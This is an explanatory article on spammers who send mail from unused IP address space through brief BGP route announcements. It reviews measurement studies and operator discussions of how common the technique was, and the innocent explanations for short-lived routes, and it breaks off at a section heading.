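# Spam sent from unused address space through short-lived BGP announcements

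## How a spammer can borrow unused addresses for a few minutes

Some spammers send mail from internet addresses that they have neither bought nor rented. They announce a block of unused addresses to the internet's routing system, connect to mail servers from that block, and then withdraw the route, sometimes only minutes later. Such a route is called a hit-and-run announcement. "Short-lived" here means under one day, unless a study sets another limit.

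The trick matters because so much anti-spam work starts from the sender's address. Spammers forge mail headers and relay messages through other people's machines, but most investigators still trust the address of the machine that connected directly to their own server. St Sauver (2006), in *Route Injection and Spam*, a talk to an industry group fighting email abuse, described how an investigator usually looks that address up in whois, the public record of who holds which addresses, and gets an organisation's name. But someone other than the holder may be using the address, so an investigator who has not checked how it was routed when the mail arrived may go after the wrong party.

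### Prefixes, routes and the most specific match

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, written as four numbers between 0 and 255. Routers keep routes for prefixes rather than for each address. A prefix is a contiguous block of addresses that share the same opening bits, and it is written with a slash followed by the number of shared bits. A shorter prefix has fewer shared bits and is a bigger block. A /24 leaves 8 bits free and holds 256 addresses, while a /8 leaves 24 free and holds about 16.8 million.

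The internet is made up of autonomous systems (ASes), each a network or group of networks under one operator, with its own number. ASes learn how to reach one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Its primary function, according to *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), is to exchange information about which networks are reachable. An AS that wants traffic for a prefix sends an announcement to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Each AS adds its own number to the path, and the AS at the far end of the path is the origin AS. A withdrawal travels the same way and removes the route. Most small networks reach the rest of the internet through an upstream provider, a larger network that accepts their announcements and passes them on.

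When announced prefixes overlap, routers apply longest-prefix match, which means they forward traffic along the route for the most specific announced prefix that contains its destination. The table below shows an example that uses addresses and AS numbers reserved for documentation.

| Announced prefix | Addresses covered | Origin AS |
|---|---|---|
| 198.51.100.0/24 | 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255 | AS 64500 |
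| 198.51.100.0/26 | 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.63 | AS 64501 |
| 198.51.100.128/25 | 198.51.100.128 to 198.51.100.255 | AS 64502 |

A packet for 198.51.100.20 matches both the /24 and the /26, and goes to AS 64501 because the /26 is more specific. A packet for 198.51.100.200 goes to AS 64502. Only the 64 addresses from .64 to .127 have no narrower route, so AS 64500 receives traffic for those and for nothing else, although it has announced the whole /24. If AS 64500 withdraws its route, the 64 addresses become unreachable and the two other networks notice no change. (The example is smaller than life. Many providers ignore routes more specific than a /24.)

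If AS 64500 had no right to the /24, the routing table would look the same. *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* (2006), from the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, states that BGP has no internal mechanism against forged routing data. Two neighbouring routers can authenticate their connection, which stops an outsider from posing as one of them. Subramanian writes in *Security and Predictability* that this check covers "who is speaking but not what they say", so a genuine customer announcing a false route passes it.

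The remaining safeguard is the neighbour's own filtering. St Sauver described careful providers that ask a new customer for a letter of authorisation, look up each prefix in whois, or require the customer to record its routes in a public registry, which the provider can use to build filters automatically. He also described providers that accepted whatever a customer announced, and sales staff who saw no reason to ask questions once the customer's payment had cleared. One lax upstream provider can be enough, because operators of the networks beyond it know even less about what its customer is entitled to announce. They can now check a route against a signed route authorisation, but only if the address holder has issued one and their routers test for it.

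### What counts as unused

Announcing addresses that somebody is using tends to attract attention quickly, because it diverts the rightful user's traffic and disrupts their service. A spammer who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has a reason to look for idle space. Announcing different kinds of idle space raises different alarms.

Bogons are address blocks that should never appear in global routing because they are reserved or no registry has allocated them. Lists of bogons are public, and many networks filter against them. For that reason, St Sauver thought them a poor choice for spammers trying to avoid notice.

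Some address space is registered to a holder but has no route in the global routing table. Some of it dates from the early years of the internet, when companies received blocks that they never needed or that remained registered to them after they closed. If a company closed without returning its addresses, there may be no network staff left to notice someone else announcing them. Other blocks belong to active organizations with more addresses than they can use. Cisco's *Help my IP address has been hijacked* describes such registered, idle prefixes as "ripe for abuse". Announcing one of them interrupts nobody's service, and monitoring systems have no competing route to compare it with.

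A spammer could also use gaps inside a block that its holder does announce. A university might announce a /16 and leave many of its 65,536 addresses idle. A false announcement of a slice of that block would be more specific than the university's own route, so it would win the traffic for the slice. But it would be easy to see, because the legitimate route covering it would have a different origin AS. In *Spammers and BGP*, software developer Byington (2008) tested the spam claims on live mail servers and noted that many routers may also drop such a small announcement, and that the slice may turn out to be in use.

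A hijack of a gap succeeds because its route is the most specific. A spammer can instead announce a very large covering prefix, which is the least specific route in the table. Routers prefer every legitimate route within that prefix, so the spammer receives only traffic for addresses that nobody else has announced, as AS 64500 does in the example.

Operators often confuse "unallocated" with "unannounced", and the difference matters to an investigator. In October 2009 an engineer at the classified-advertising site Craigslist told the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list about spam from a /20 that the American address registry listed as unallocated. The block must have been announced, because the mail arrived. It then emerged that a hosting company held the block legitimately and the registry's database was out of date, so the apparent bogon was, in the engineer's words,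 "just a normal case of spam".

### Why the sender needs a route back

In *dealing with bogon spam*, Church (2009) asked how a connection can be set up if the addresses have no route. It can't, so the route has to exist while the spam is being sent.

Any computer can put a false source address on an outgoing packet, which is enough for attacks that do not need replies. Sending mail does need them, because the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) runs over the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which opens every connection with a three-part handshake. The sender transmits an opening packet, the mail server replies to that packet's source address with a 32-bit number, and the sender must acknowledge that number. If the reply went elsewhere, the sender must guess the number from about four billion possibilities.

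After the TCP handshake, the sender gives its own name, the message's return address and the recipients, and the server replies to each step before the sender transmits the message text. Routers use longest-prefix match to forward these replies towards the sender's claimed IP address. A spammer using borrowed addresses therefore needs a route that brings the replies back, and the BGP announcement provides it.

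An older trick was a kind of forgery, but with a working return path. Around 2001, by Byington's account, spammers began to combine a fast internet connection, from a provider that did not check the source addresses on outgoing packets, with a second connection that could be slow. The spammer sent the mail over the fast link with the slow link's address on it, and the receiving server's acknowledgements came back over the slow link. To the recipient, the spam seemed to come from the slow connection. The trick got past AOL and other providers that had blocked mail traffic only in the outbound direction, and they responded by blocking it in both directions.

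### Announce, send, withdraw

In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), Ramachandran and Feamster described the steps they believed a small, persistent group of spammers was following.

1. The spammer announces a prefix through an upstream provider that does not filter it. The route spreads from network to network until the mail servers' own networks have it.
2. Machines with addresses inside the prefix connect to mail servers and deliver spam. To the receiving server these are ordinary connections from ordinary addresses.
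3. The spammer withdraws the route shortly after the spam has gone out. Anyone who later tries to trace or contact the sending address finds no path to it.

In a 2009 reply to Church, network engineer Jon Lewis wrote that the recipient sees the spam the next morning, looks for someone to complain to, and either writes to the wrong people or finds that whois doesn't help.

The size of the blocks surprised Ramachandran and Feamster. They had found short-lived routes for entire /8s, with the spam coming from addresses scattered across the unused parts. They called this variant "spectrum agility", and *Spamming with BGP Spectrum Agility*, their slides for an operators' meeting, credits the word "agility" to the network researcher Randy Bush. According to them, a large block helps the spammer because networks that discard very small prefixes let it through, and because its millions of addresses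 allow a sender to use a different one each time. Organisations with live routes inside the /8 also keep all their traffic, so they have nothing to notice.

St Sauver called the idea "potentially very, very, evil" but also listed its weaknesses. There are few /8s, so anyone looking can easily spot a false one. A rival can take over the space by announcing more specific prefixes, such as /9s. A route that repeatedly appears and vanishes may also trigger damping, in which routers temporarily suppress unstable routes. He left open whether damping would be a problem, because the European operators' group had by then advised providers to stop using it.

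### Blocklists and spam traps

Spammers go to this trouble mainly to avoid blocklists, which are published lists of addresses or prefixes from which mail servers or routers refuse traffic. Most mail blocklists work through the Domain Name System, the internet's directory for translating names into addresses. When a machine connects, the mail server sends a query containing that machine's address, and the answer shows whether the address is listed. If it is, the server can refuse the message or filter it more strictly. In 2006, Ramachandran and Feamster counted more than 30 widely used lists, each with its own maintainers and criteria for adding an address.

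IP addresses are often blocklisted for sending mail to a spam trap, which is an email address or a whole domain with no legitimate use. Nobody has subscribed to anything with it and no correspondent knows it, so all mail it receives is spam, and the connecting IP address is evidence of the source. Researchers also use spam traps to collect samples.

Blocklists assume that addresses that have sent spam are likely to send it again, an assumption Byington stated explicitly. A spammer who could use more or less arbitrary addresses would break that correlation. Buying addresses honestly works only briefly, because new space loses most of its value as soon as blocklists include it. A registry will not grant more space because spamming ruined the old block, and the paperwork lets lawyers and prosecutors identify the buyer.

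### Botnets, rented addresses and long hijacks

Even when researchers first measured this technique, most spam came from botnets instead. A botnet is a group of infected computers under one controller, and its spam comes from the addresses of the people and firms who own those computers. Nearly three-quarters of the addresses that Ramachandran and Feamster tied to one botnet sent mail to their trap domain for less than two minutes. A short burst of spam from an address is therefore poor evidence of a short-lived BGP announcement. How long the route lasted is better evidence, because a bot's route normally stays up long after the bot stops sending.

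Some spammers buy connectivity from a provider that tolerates them and send from rented addresses. This is not a hijack, even if the route is short-lived, because a hijack is the announcement of a prefix without the consent of its registered holder.

Other hijacks happen without the holder's consent but last for weeks or months. St Sauver associated most of these with forgotten address blocks that someone had brought back into use. A hijacker who intends to keep a block has to be able to answer questions about it, and some registered companies with names like the original holder's, then tried to persuade the address registry to change the contact details. In November 2003 Ray Wong told NANOG that another network was announcing a /24 he had left dormant and hoped to use again. The registry kept rejecting his updates. By then he expected the block to stay on blocklists permanently and was thinking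 of giving it back.

### Anecdotes before measurement

Operators talked about the hit-and-run version for years before anyone counted cases, and some of their accounts are weaker evidence than later citations suggest. Todd (2002), in *AS number inconsistencies*, described rogue networks that appeared and disappeared "whack-a-mole" style to make the culprit harder to find. Ramachandran and Feamster cite his message as a report about spammers, but Todd said the purpose was disruption and did not mention spam. They also cite a 2004 book by a pseudonymous spammer, a 2005 *Wall Street Journal* article and Feamster's own informal observations.

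The 2003 thread that Wong posted in began with another operator's complaint about a supposedly hijacked block. One participant had seen no route for the block in about three weeks. He acknowledged that he could have missed an announcement lasting only minutes, but thought it much more likely that a spammer had put the addresses in forged mail headers. Cowie then checked the records of Renesys, a company that monitored routing, and reported in *Hijacked IP space* (2003) that they showed no announcement of the block or any part of it since January 2002.

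Spammers said to hijack address blocks in this way later also became known as "fly-by spammers", a term Vervier and Thonnard use in *SpamTracer*. The paper still called it an open conjecture that stolen addresses let these spammers get past filters unnoticed.

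## Matching spam to short-lived routes: the first measurements

Cowie answered the 2003 complaint by looking up one address block in stored routing records. To find out how often spammers use brief routes, an investigator has to repeat that lookup for every message, using a mail log and a log of BGP updates that cover the same hours. Ramachandran and Feamster published the first such comparison in 2006. They had doubted that the technique was common, because announcing a route takes more skill than buying access to a botnet.

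### A mail log and a routing log from one network

The researchers collected the mail at a domain they had registered and given no real users, so the whole domain worked as a spam trap. Between 5 August 2004 and early January 2006, it received 10,103,837 messages from about 1.2 million IP addresses.

Their server ran Mail Avenger, a mail program that can test a sender as a message arrives. It accepted mail for any user name at the domain. For each message, it recorded the connecting machine's address, looked that address up in eight blocklists and ran a traceroute, which lists the routers on the way to an address. It also recorded a guess at the sender's operating system, based on small differences in how systems handle TCP. The researchers wanted data that a sender cannot easily forge, and none of this comes from the message headers.

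For the routing log, they placed a BGP monitor in the same network. A border router, which connects a network to its neighbours, may receive several routes to a prefix and picks one as the best. The monitor received an update only when that choice changed, so it missed many of the BGP messages that reached the router. This matters little here, because when the last route to a prefix disappears, the router has no best route left and the withdrawal goes into the log. A route that lasts ten minutes therefore leaves two entries ten minutes apart.

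Keeping both logs in one network also removes a source of error. Announcements take time to spread and some networks filter them out, so the routes recorded by a collector elsewhere may differ from those the mail server's network had.

### Joining the two logs

The investigator takes a message's connecting address and arrival time and rebuilds the routing table as it stood at that moment. Longest-prefix match then identifies the route that would have carried the server's replies. The routing log records when that route appeared and when it next disappeared, and the time between the two is its lifetime. The messages in this table are invented, and their addresses are reserved for documentation.

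| Sending address | Message arrived | Matching prefix | Route appeared | Route withdrawn | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.77 | 14:06 | 203.0.113.0/24 | 14:02 | 14:11 | 9 minutes |
| 198.51.100.20 | 14:07 | 198.51.100.0/24 | three months earlier | still up | over a day |
| 192.0.2.9 | 14:09 | 192.0.2.0/24 | 13:50 | 18:20 | 4.5 hours |

The message from 203.0.113.77 fits a hit-and-run announcement, and the one from 198.51.100.20 looks like ordinary spam from an infected computer. The message from 192.0.2.9 is harder to judge because the join gives the same result whether a spammer announced that prefix for the afternoon or a small firm with an unreliable line has an infected PC.

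Ramachandran and Feamster classed a route as short-lived if it lasted less than a day. They plotted the lifetimes of the routes behind their spam partly to find a reasonable threshold, and nearly all of those routes lasted longer than a day. A day is still a coarse threshold, because it puts a nine-minute route and a twenty-hour route in the same class. Matching millions of messages against a changing routing table took a lot of computation in 2006, so they ran the lifetime analysis only on the spam from September to December 2005.

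### Ten minutes on 30 September 2005

The study's clearest example involves 61.0.0.0/8, which is part of the Asia-Pacific registry's address space. The plot of the event covers 13:20 to 13:35.

1. A route for the whole /8 appears, with AS 4678 as its origin.
2. Spam reaches the trap from addresses inside the block while the route is up.
3. The withdrawal arrives, and the route for the /8 is gone.

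The paper does not give a time for each step, but Ramachandran and Feamster's slides give the length of the announcement as about ten minutes.

The hit-and-run account predicts this order, but on its own the order is weaker evidence than it looks. The trap received an average of about 135 messages every ten minutes over its lifetime, and 61.0.0.0/8 was one of the ranges that sent a lot of mail of every kind. A few messages from the block would probably have arrived in any ten minutes, because networks inside it with their own narrower routes could send mail whether or not the /8 was announced. A single event like this could be a typing mistake at a Japanese provider that coincided with the usual spam.

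### The same large blocks, repeatedly

Ramachandran and Feamster knew that a misconfigured router can briefly announce the wrong prefix. They became suspicious because the short-lived announcements, most notably those for three prefixes, kept recurring, covered very large address blocks and typically coincided with spam.

| Prefix | Origin AS in the route | Who held that AS number |
|---|---|---|
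| 66.0.0.0/8 | AS 21562 | an internet provider in Indianapolis |
| 82.0.0.0/8 | AS 8717 | an internet provider in Sofia |
| 61.0.0.0/8 | AS 4678 | Canon Network Communications, Japan |

The 61.0.0.0/8 announcements were less persistent than the other two. For 82.0.0.0/8, the researchers plotted most of two days at the end of December 2004, well before the four months of the lifetime analysis, so the case studies and the prevalence figures come from partly different periods. Feamster showed network operators a second pattern at a meeting in June 2006. Petach (2006), who posted his notes of the talk as *2006.06.06 NANOG-NOTES network-level spam behaviour*, recorded it as announcement, spam and withdrawal "on a minute-by-minute basis". A router fault could produce a similar pattern, and Petach noted the suggestion that hijack alerts might help to tell a real hijack from a flapping route, a legitimate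 route that keeps going up and down.

Most of the scattered sending addresses appeared at the trap only once. Many were in space that a registry had allocated but nobody was announcing. On 6 February 2006 Ramachandran and Feamster ran traceroutes to them, and 60–80% were unreachable, depending on the /8.

The 60–80% of addresses that failed a traceroute are consistent with withdrawn routes. The other 20–40% still had a working path, which unused addresses should not have after their route is withdrawn, so some of the spam probably came from networks that were on the internet all along. The researchers reported no traceroutes to ordinary spam sources for comparison, and some of those would fail too, for example when the owner of an infected home computer has switched it off.

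They already had better data from Mail Avenger, which had run a traceroute as each message arrived. Those results could have shown whether the path back to the sender went through the suspicious origin AS. According to Petach's notes, the network researcher Randy Bush remarked at the June meeting that nobody had yet used the results.

Another clue came from a sinkhole, a server that stands in for a botnet's controller. Over a day and a half in April 2005, it recorded 117,268 computers infected with the Bobax worm, 4,693 of which also appeared in the spam log. Addresses beginning with 60 to 67 held many of the spam sources but relatively few of the Bobax machines, so Ramachandran and Feamster suspected that spammers were using some other method there. Two of the three recurring /8s fall in that range. But Bobax was only one botnet, and others may have had more machines in that range.

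### Who made the announcements

The origin AS in a route does not reliably identify the culprit, because BGP does not stop an announcer from putting false AS numbers in the path. Many of the paths for these short-lived routes contained AS numbers that no registry had yet assigned. No real network could have had such a number, so somebody had probably made up part of the path, perhaps to make the route harder to trace. According to Petach's notes, some of the inserted numbers were well known, which would make a false path look more legitimate.

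If part of a path is false, the origin may be false too, so Canon Network Communications and the providers in Indianapolis and Sofia may have had nothing to do with the spam. The same may be true of the upstream providers. In November 2006, Hank Nussbacher told NANOG that two networks' upstreams were at fault for another strange hijack because they had let the routes through. Feamster replied that even the immediate upstreams might not be responsible, because so much of the path in such cases appeared to be forged.

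### How much of the spam it was

In the four months from September 2005, almost 99% of the routes that matched a spam source had been up continuously for at least a day. Ramachandran and Feamster concluded that about 1% of spam came over routes that lasted less than a day. They moved from a share of routes to a share of spam, but the two need not be equal, because some routes may carry far more messages than others. During the periods when short-lived routes were most common, as much as 10% of the spam coincided with them. If the 1% held for all the spam the trap collected, it would amount to about 100,000 messages.

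Ramachandran and Feamster first gave about 10% as the overall share of spam from short-lived routes, in a February 2006 technical report that examined ten days in August 2005. When they widened the sample to four months for the published paper, the overall share fell to about 1%, and 10% became the level for busy periods. Later works that cite 10% may be referring to either figure.

Even for busy periods, the 10% figure is a maximum, because the join counts every message that arrived during a short-lived route, whatever the reason for the route. It therefore includes spam from infected computers behind unstable lines as well as spam from hijackers. Ramachandran and Feamster labeled the figure an "upper bound" in their slides and warned that while some cases were clearly intentional, "others might be flapping".

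Ramachandran and Feamster had reason to think that spam often coincided with short-lived routes by chance. They ranked ASes by how persistently they originated short-lived routes with spam, and again by how much spam came over those routes. Only Canon's AS 4678 and Telekom Malaysia's AS 4788 made the top ten on both lists. Many of the high-volume ASes did not appear to be hijacking anything, and the researchers thought their spam might have come from bots that happened to be sending while a route was briefly up. Telekom Malaysia sent the most spam over short-lived routes, but this was only about 15% of its total, and the rest came over routes that had been up for a day or more. That is roughly what one would expect from a big provider with many infected customers and some unstable routes. The researchers suspected intent mainly in the ASes that kept announcing very large address blocks, and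 most of those ASes were not the biggest senders of spam.

The upper limit also applies only to spam that one domain received, so the data omit any spammer who used brief routes but never mailed that domain. Ramachandran and Feamster acknowledged that the technique might be more common than they could observe, and they could not tell whether it was growing. They found it worrying but inconclusive that many of the ASes that sent the most spam this way seemed to be newcomers.

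### Why such large blocks

Ramachandran and Feamster thought that spammers chose /8s to get past route filters and to have plenty of fresh addresses. Their data partly support the second reason. Most addresses appeared once, and only half of the addresses that sent spam over short-lived routes were on any of the eight blocklists at the time.

It is less clear that anyone was really moving from address to address. The slides state that the same sender usually returned with a different address, but when someone at the June 2006 talk asked how many machines were behind these addresses, Feamster answered, by Petach's account, that he had not checked. The published paper allows for either many machines or a smaller number that changed addresses. A few machines hopping around a /8 would need the hijacked route, but a botnet seen from a single domain also looks like many unrelated machines sending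 one message each.

Ramachandran and Feamster thought spammers might use brief routes to hide bots. At the talk, the computer scientist Steve Bellovin asked whether bots were tunnelling their traffic to whoever was announcing the routes, but Feamster did not know.

The researchers were most puzzled that some of the addresses belonged to blocks that registries had already allocated, since a spammer with a whole /8 could easily have used only unallocated space. They wrote that they were "at a loss" to explain it. Perhaps the sending software picked addresses at random and nobody bothered to exclude allocated blocks, because the holder of an unannounced block was unlikely to notice, but nothing in their data tests this explanation.

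### A university's mail, spam and otherwise

A spam trap receives no legitimate mail, so it cannot show how often ordinary mail arrives over a short-lived route. In *Behavioral Characteristics of Spammers and Their Network Reachability Properties*, Duan, Gopalan and Yuan (2007) studied both spam and legitimate mail to check a remark by the internet engineer Paul Vixie that spam from some senders arrives soon after their prefix is announced.

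Their log came from a mail server at Florida State University that relayed messages for 53 subdomains. Between 25 August and 24 October 2005, with one day missing, it handled 25,249,756 messages, and the filter SpamAssassin marked 18,537,364 of them as spam. The researchers had no access to the messages' contents, so they had to accept the filter's errors. For routing they used the updates that one network had sent to RouteViews, the public route collector at the University of Oregon. They converted the mail server's local times to GMT, since a difference of a few hours would have ruined the match. They then replayed the updates to rebuild the routing table as it stood when each message arrived.

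Because the two logs were collected in different places, some messages arrived when RouteViews had no route to the sender. Duan and colleagues assigned those messages to the most specific matching prefix they had seen earlier, or to the nearest period when that prefix was announced. This was reasonable, but their timings are less precise than those from the spam trap as a result.

They treated each announced prefix as one network and sorted the 68,732 networks by what each had sent. Then they measured a network's "life duration", the time from the first announcement of its prefix to the last withdrawal within the two months.

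| Mail received from the network | Share of networks | Life under one day | Life of a week or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only spam | 43% | over 4% | about 6% |
| Spam and legitimate mail | 47% | 1.6% | about 2% |
| Only legitimate mail | 10% | about 1% | about 2% |

Networks that sent only spam were about three times as likely as the others to exist for a week or less. Of the 29,574 spam-only networks in the data, 6%, or nearly 1,800 prefixes, were this short-lived.

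Duan and colleagues chose 222.46.32.0/20, a block of 4,096 addresses, as their typical case. Its route appeared at around 2:00 on 11 October 2005 and was withdrawn at around 9:00 the next morning. Spam arrived from about 7:00 to 17:00 on the first day. They found no trace of the prefix in the two months before or after. The case is suggestive, but the route was up for five hours before the first spam arrived and for sixteen hours after the last. The spammer may have been mailing other people during those hours. The route lasted about 31 hours, so the one-day limit would have excluded it. If spammers often kept their routes up that long, the 1% figure from the spam trap does not include them.

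Duan and colleagues wrote that about 6% of "network-level spammers" use the technique, or 4% with a one-day limit on the route's lifetime. The data do not quite support this, because the researchers did not test whether the announcer had the holder's consent, and 2% of the networks that sent only legitimate mail were equally short-lived. The label "spam only" is also unreliable, because 58% of those networks sent ten messages or fewer. A network that sent three spam messages to Florida may have sent plenty of legitimate mail elsewhere. The technique's share of spam is also much smaller than its share of networks might suggest, since all the spam-only networks together, long-lived and short-lived, sent 8.3% of the spam.

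### Two measures of a brief route

A route that goes up and down a hundred times in two months has one long lifetime but a hundred short periods of reachability. Ramachandran and Feamster had measured the individual periods. When Duan and colleagues also measured them, the link with spam largely disappeared. Short periods were more common among the networks that sent only legitimate mail, perhaps because a few of those networks were extremely unstable.

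They also looked at one prefix, 62.215.96.0/19, whose route kept disappearing and returning, with spam after some of the announcements. They pointed out that spam from an unstable network will always seem to follow announcements, because any message has to arrive while there is a route to its sender. The pattern can therefore look like a series of hit-and-run episodes even if nobody announced the route to send spam. A spammer who did announce a route for that purpose should send mail in most of the periods when it was up. Only about 60% of the networks that sent only spam sent mail in more than half of their periods, compared with about 65% of those that sent only legitimate mail and over 80% of those that sent both. However, spammers may have sent mail to other recipients during the remaining periods.

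Their message counts are their most useful figures for judging the 2006 result. About 1.5% of the university's spam arrived over routes that had been up for less than a day, close to the 1% from the spam trap in an overlapping period. For legitimate mail the share was 0.5%. Ordinary instability evidently puts some mail of every kind into the short-lived class, so it must account for part of the spam trap's 1%. If spam sources were no more prone to unstable routes than other senders, about two-thirds of the university's 1.5% would remain unexplained. But they probably were more prone, so the share due to deliberate announcements could be smaller.

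Duan and colleagues concluded that spammers were more likely to use a prefix briefly and abandon it than to announce it repeatedly. This need not contradict the recurring /8s, because the two studies counted different things. Three large prefixes among 68,732 networks would barely affect the percentages, however often they came back. About 93% of the spam-only networks were between a /19 and a /24, far smaller than a /8. The researchers received no spam from the /8s that the global address authority had reserved, probably, they thought, because of providers' filters.

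### Probing the addresses themselves

Both studies relied on timing, which cannot show who was using an address. Hu and Mao (2007), in *Accurate Real-time Identification of IP Prefix Hijacking*, added probes of the machines behind a route. When a BGP update looked suspicious, they contacted hosts in the prefix from several places on the internet and compared properties such as the operating system. If an address seemed to belong to different machines depending on where the probe came from, two networks were probably using the prefix at once. Hu and Mao also compared their suspicious prefixes with the sources of mail to a spam trap, and took the strong correlation as support for their method. This correlation has the same weakness as the earlier ones. The probes are better evidence, but they work best when the rightful holder has machines online to compare with, and idle address space may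 have none.

Wilcox, Papadopoulos and Heidemann (2010), in *Correlating Spam Activity with IP Address Characteristics*, also probed addresses, but not to test for hijacks. They used a September 2009 survey that pinged every address in about 20,000 /24s roughly every 11 minutes for two weeks. They compared it with spam reports from customers of eSoft, a security company, and found spam sources in 4,126 of the /24s and none in the other 15,876.

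The /24s with spam sources were less available on average. Availability, the share of pings that got a reply, averaged above one half in 50% of them and in 72% of the others. Their machines also stayed up for less time, with median uptime over 14 hours in 42% of the /24s with spam sources and 70% of the rest. Wilcox and colleagues attributed the difference to dynamic addresses, which a provider lends to one customer and later gives to another. Host names supported this explanation, since words such as "dynamic" were about twice as common among the spam sources.

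An address can have a short uptime of this kind while the route to its whole block stays in place, because the computer may be off or the provider may have reassigned the address. A BGP withdrawal would make every address in a /24 unreachable at once, but Wilcox and colleagues averaged over each block and did not look for this. Their results therefore neither confirm nor refute the 2006 findings on hit-and-run announcements. They do show that spam sources in general are harder to reach than other machines, so some of the 60–80% that did not answer the traceroutes of February 2006 may have been ordinary bots that were offline by then.

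## Ruling out innocent explanations

An investigator who has matched a spam message to a short-lived route has to rule out several innocent explanations before calling the route a hit-and-run announcement. For example, the message may have arrived while the route was up but come over a different one, or the holder of the address space may have permitted the route.

| Innocent explanation | What happens | What to check |
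|---|---|---|
| A narrower route carried the mail | Someone briefly announces a large prefix, and spam arrives from a stable network inside it | The longest-prefix match at the moment of the connection |
| Configuration mistake | A router announces far more addresses than its operator intended | Whether any mail used the mistaken route |
| Unstable route | A legitimate route goes up and down while infected machines behind it send spam | The earlier history of the prefix, and lists of infected machines |
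| Change of aggregation | A holder splits its block into smaller routes, or merges them again | Whether the same origin AS also announces an enclosing prefix |
| Change of provider | A route disappears and returns with a new neighbour or a new origin AS | Whether the old and new networks have a business relationship |
| Rented space | The holder lets a spammer use the addresses | Registry records, and the accounts of the holder and the upstream provider |

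Rented space is innocent only as far as routing goes, and the holder should know who the tenant was.

### The route that carried the mail

The 2006 findings soon reached a wider audience. Josephsen's *Homeless Vikings*, a 2007 article on the history of the spam wars, cited short-lived BGP hijacks to argue that one of the two main ways of fighting spam might ultimately fail. Byington doubted that the hijacks were real and wrote software to look for them.

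His objection is based on longest-prefix match, the rule that routers follow the most specific route. If someone accidentally announces 61.0.0.0/8 for ten minutes, spam that arrives meanwhile from a network with its own narrower route is not evidence that the spammer used the /8 announcement. Such coincidences can easily happen. On one of Byington's systems, 0.6% of a month's mail connections came from 61.0.0.0/8, and essentially all of them were attempts to deliver spam. The same share at the 2006 spam trap would have been about one message every ten minutes.

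Byington suspected that Ramachandran and Feamster might have skipped the longest-prefix queries, because they had mentioned the queries' "relatively high cost". But his objection doesn't apply to their 1% estimate, which is based on the last four months of 2005, for which they did run the queries.

The case studies are less secure. The 82.0.0.0/8 episode falls outside those months. The 61.0.0.0/8 episode falls inside them, but its plot probably did not depend on the queries. The plot had already appeared in Ramachandran and Feamster's earlier technical report, whose main longest-prefix analysis did not cover September. The caption describes the spam only as arriving from mail relays "in that prefix". The published paper does not give the number of messages for which one of the three recurring /8s was the longest match, which would settle the matter.

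One of the researchers' findings partly answers Byington. The many sending addresses in unannounced space had no narrower route, so replies could only have reached them through the /8. But the researchers didn't say when they checked for routes. The evidence is weaker if they checked months after the spam arrived, because some of the networks might have had routes at the time and withdrawn them before the check.

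### Large routes made by mistake

For years, a common default setting could make a router announce a whole /8 by accident. The early internet divided its addresses into fixed classes, and most addresses with a first number from 1 to 126 belonged to networks of /8 size. Cisco's router documentation page *auto-summary* shows that summarising smaller networks up to these old boundaries was the default. A router with one small network in 61.0.0.0/8 could therefore announce the entire /8.

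Network operators knew about the problem well before the spam studies. In February 2001 someone on the NANOG mailing list wondered whether a route for 64.0.0.0/8 was a trick for using the block's unannounced addresses or just the result of a badly configured router. Leinen (2001), in *64.0.0.0/8 etc*, replied that it was "certainly the latter". He explained that operators could easily forget to turn the default off and would have trouble noticing the result, because the network would attract only traffic for unused addresses, which shouldn't amount to much. By then the 64.0.0.0/8 route seemed to have gone, but one for 62.0.0.0/8 had appeared.

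All three of the recurring prefixes from 2006 (61.0.0.0/8, 66.0.0.0/8 and 82.0.0.0/8) are in the range where this default produces a /8. Each also appeared to originate in the region whose registry manages it: 61.0.0.0/8 from a Japanese provider, 66.0.0.0/8 from Indianapolis and 82.0.0.0/8 from Sofia. A provider would normally have addresses from its own region and could leak the surrounding /8 by mistake. A spammer would not need to match the region, except to make a forged origin look plausible. If the small network behind the router kept losing its connection, the router could repeatedly announce and withdraw the /8. The possibility of such a mistake weakens the argument that repeated announcements of such large blocks must be deliberate, but it does not explain the unassigned AS numbers in many of the paths or the spam from addresses that had no other route.

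The size of the prefixes can also be evidence against this explanation. On 7 June 2006, AS 23520 briefly announced a series of /8s. Networks feeding data to Renesys saw the routes for about 80 seconds on average, according to a message from the company's Todd Underwood quoted by Bush (2006), in *a fun hijack*. An engineer at the network operator Level 3 asked whether the announcements were intentional or a "classful" mistake, meaning one caused by the old address classes. Karlin (2006), in *a fun hijack*, pointed out that the AS had also announced /9s, which the old class boundaries do not produce, but he had no idea whether the announcements were intentional.

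Other mistakes can produce announcements of odd sizes. In the November 2006 NANOG thread *odd hijack*, operators discussed a network that had announced enormous blocks, including a /3, for about ten minutes. Hank Nussbacher thought "misconfiguration" was a nice word for a spammer. Michael Dillon suspected that a multinational had leaked routes from its private network, since large companies sometimes use unregistered /8s internally. Neither cited any mail sent from the blocks. Routing data alone could not distinguish between the two explanations, but a mail log with longest-prefix matches might have.

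### Routes that come and go

Ordinary instability can make a much smaller route look like a hit-and-run announcement. In May 2008 Byington was tracking about 256,000 prefixes and logged a /18 that disappeared three times in about twelve minutes, returning each time with the same origin AS. Spam that arrived at 13:55 that day would have matched a route that lasted about four minutes, and an investigator who looked only at that appearance would have missed the others.

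A router may also leak small routes when it starts up. A University of Washington researcher studying BGP mistakes, posting to NANOG as ratul, reported many announcements of more specific prefixes that disappeared within two to five minutes. He thought a router might be opening its BGP connection before its filters took effect.

A change of origin AS is stronger grounds for suspicion, but it too has ordinary causes. Byington found one organisation that announced the same /16 alternately from two of its own AS numbers, and a /19 whose origin switched between a customer and its provider. Some prefixes have two origins for years. Sediqi, Feldmann and Gasser (2023), in *Live Long and Prosper*, counted about 24,000 IPv4 prefixes in January 2023 that more than one AS had been announcing for at least 30 days. For over 40% of such prefixes, signed route authorisations covered every origin. Mergers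 accounted for many of them, including nearly 8,000 from the merger of two Turkish networks. The study left out shorter conflicts, where hijacks are more likely, but its results show why an investigator should find out how two ASes are related before concluding that one has hijacked the prefix.

### Scoring how familiar a route is

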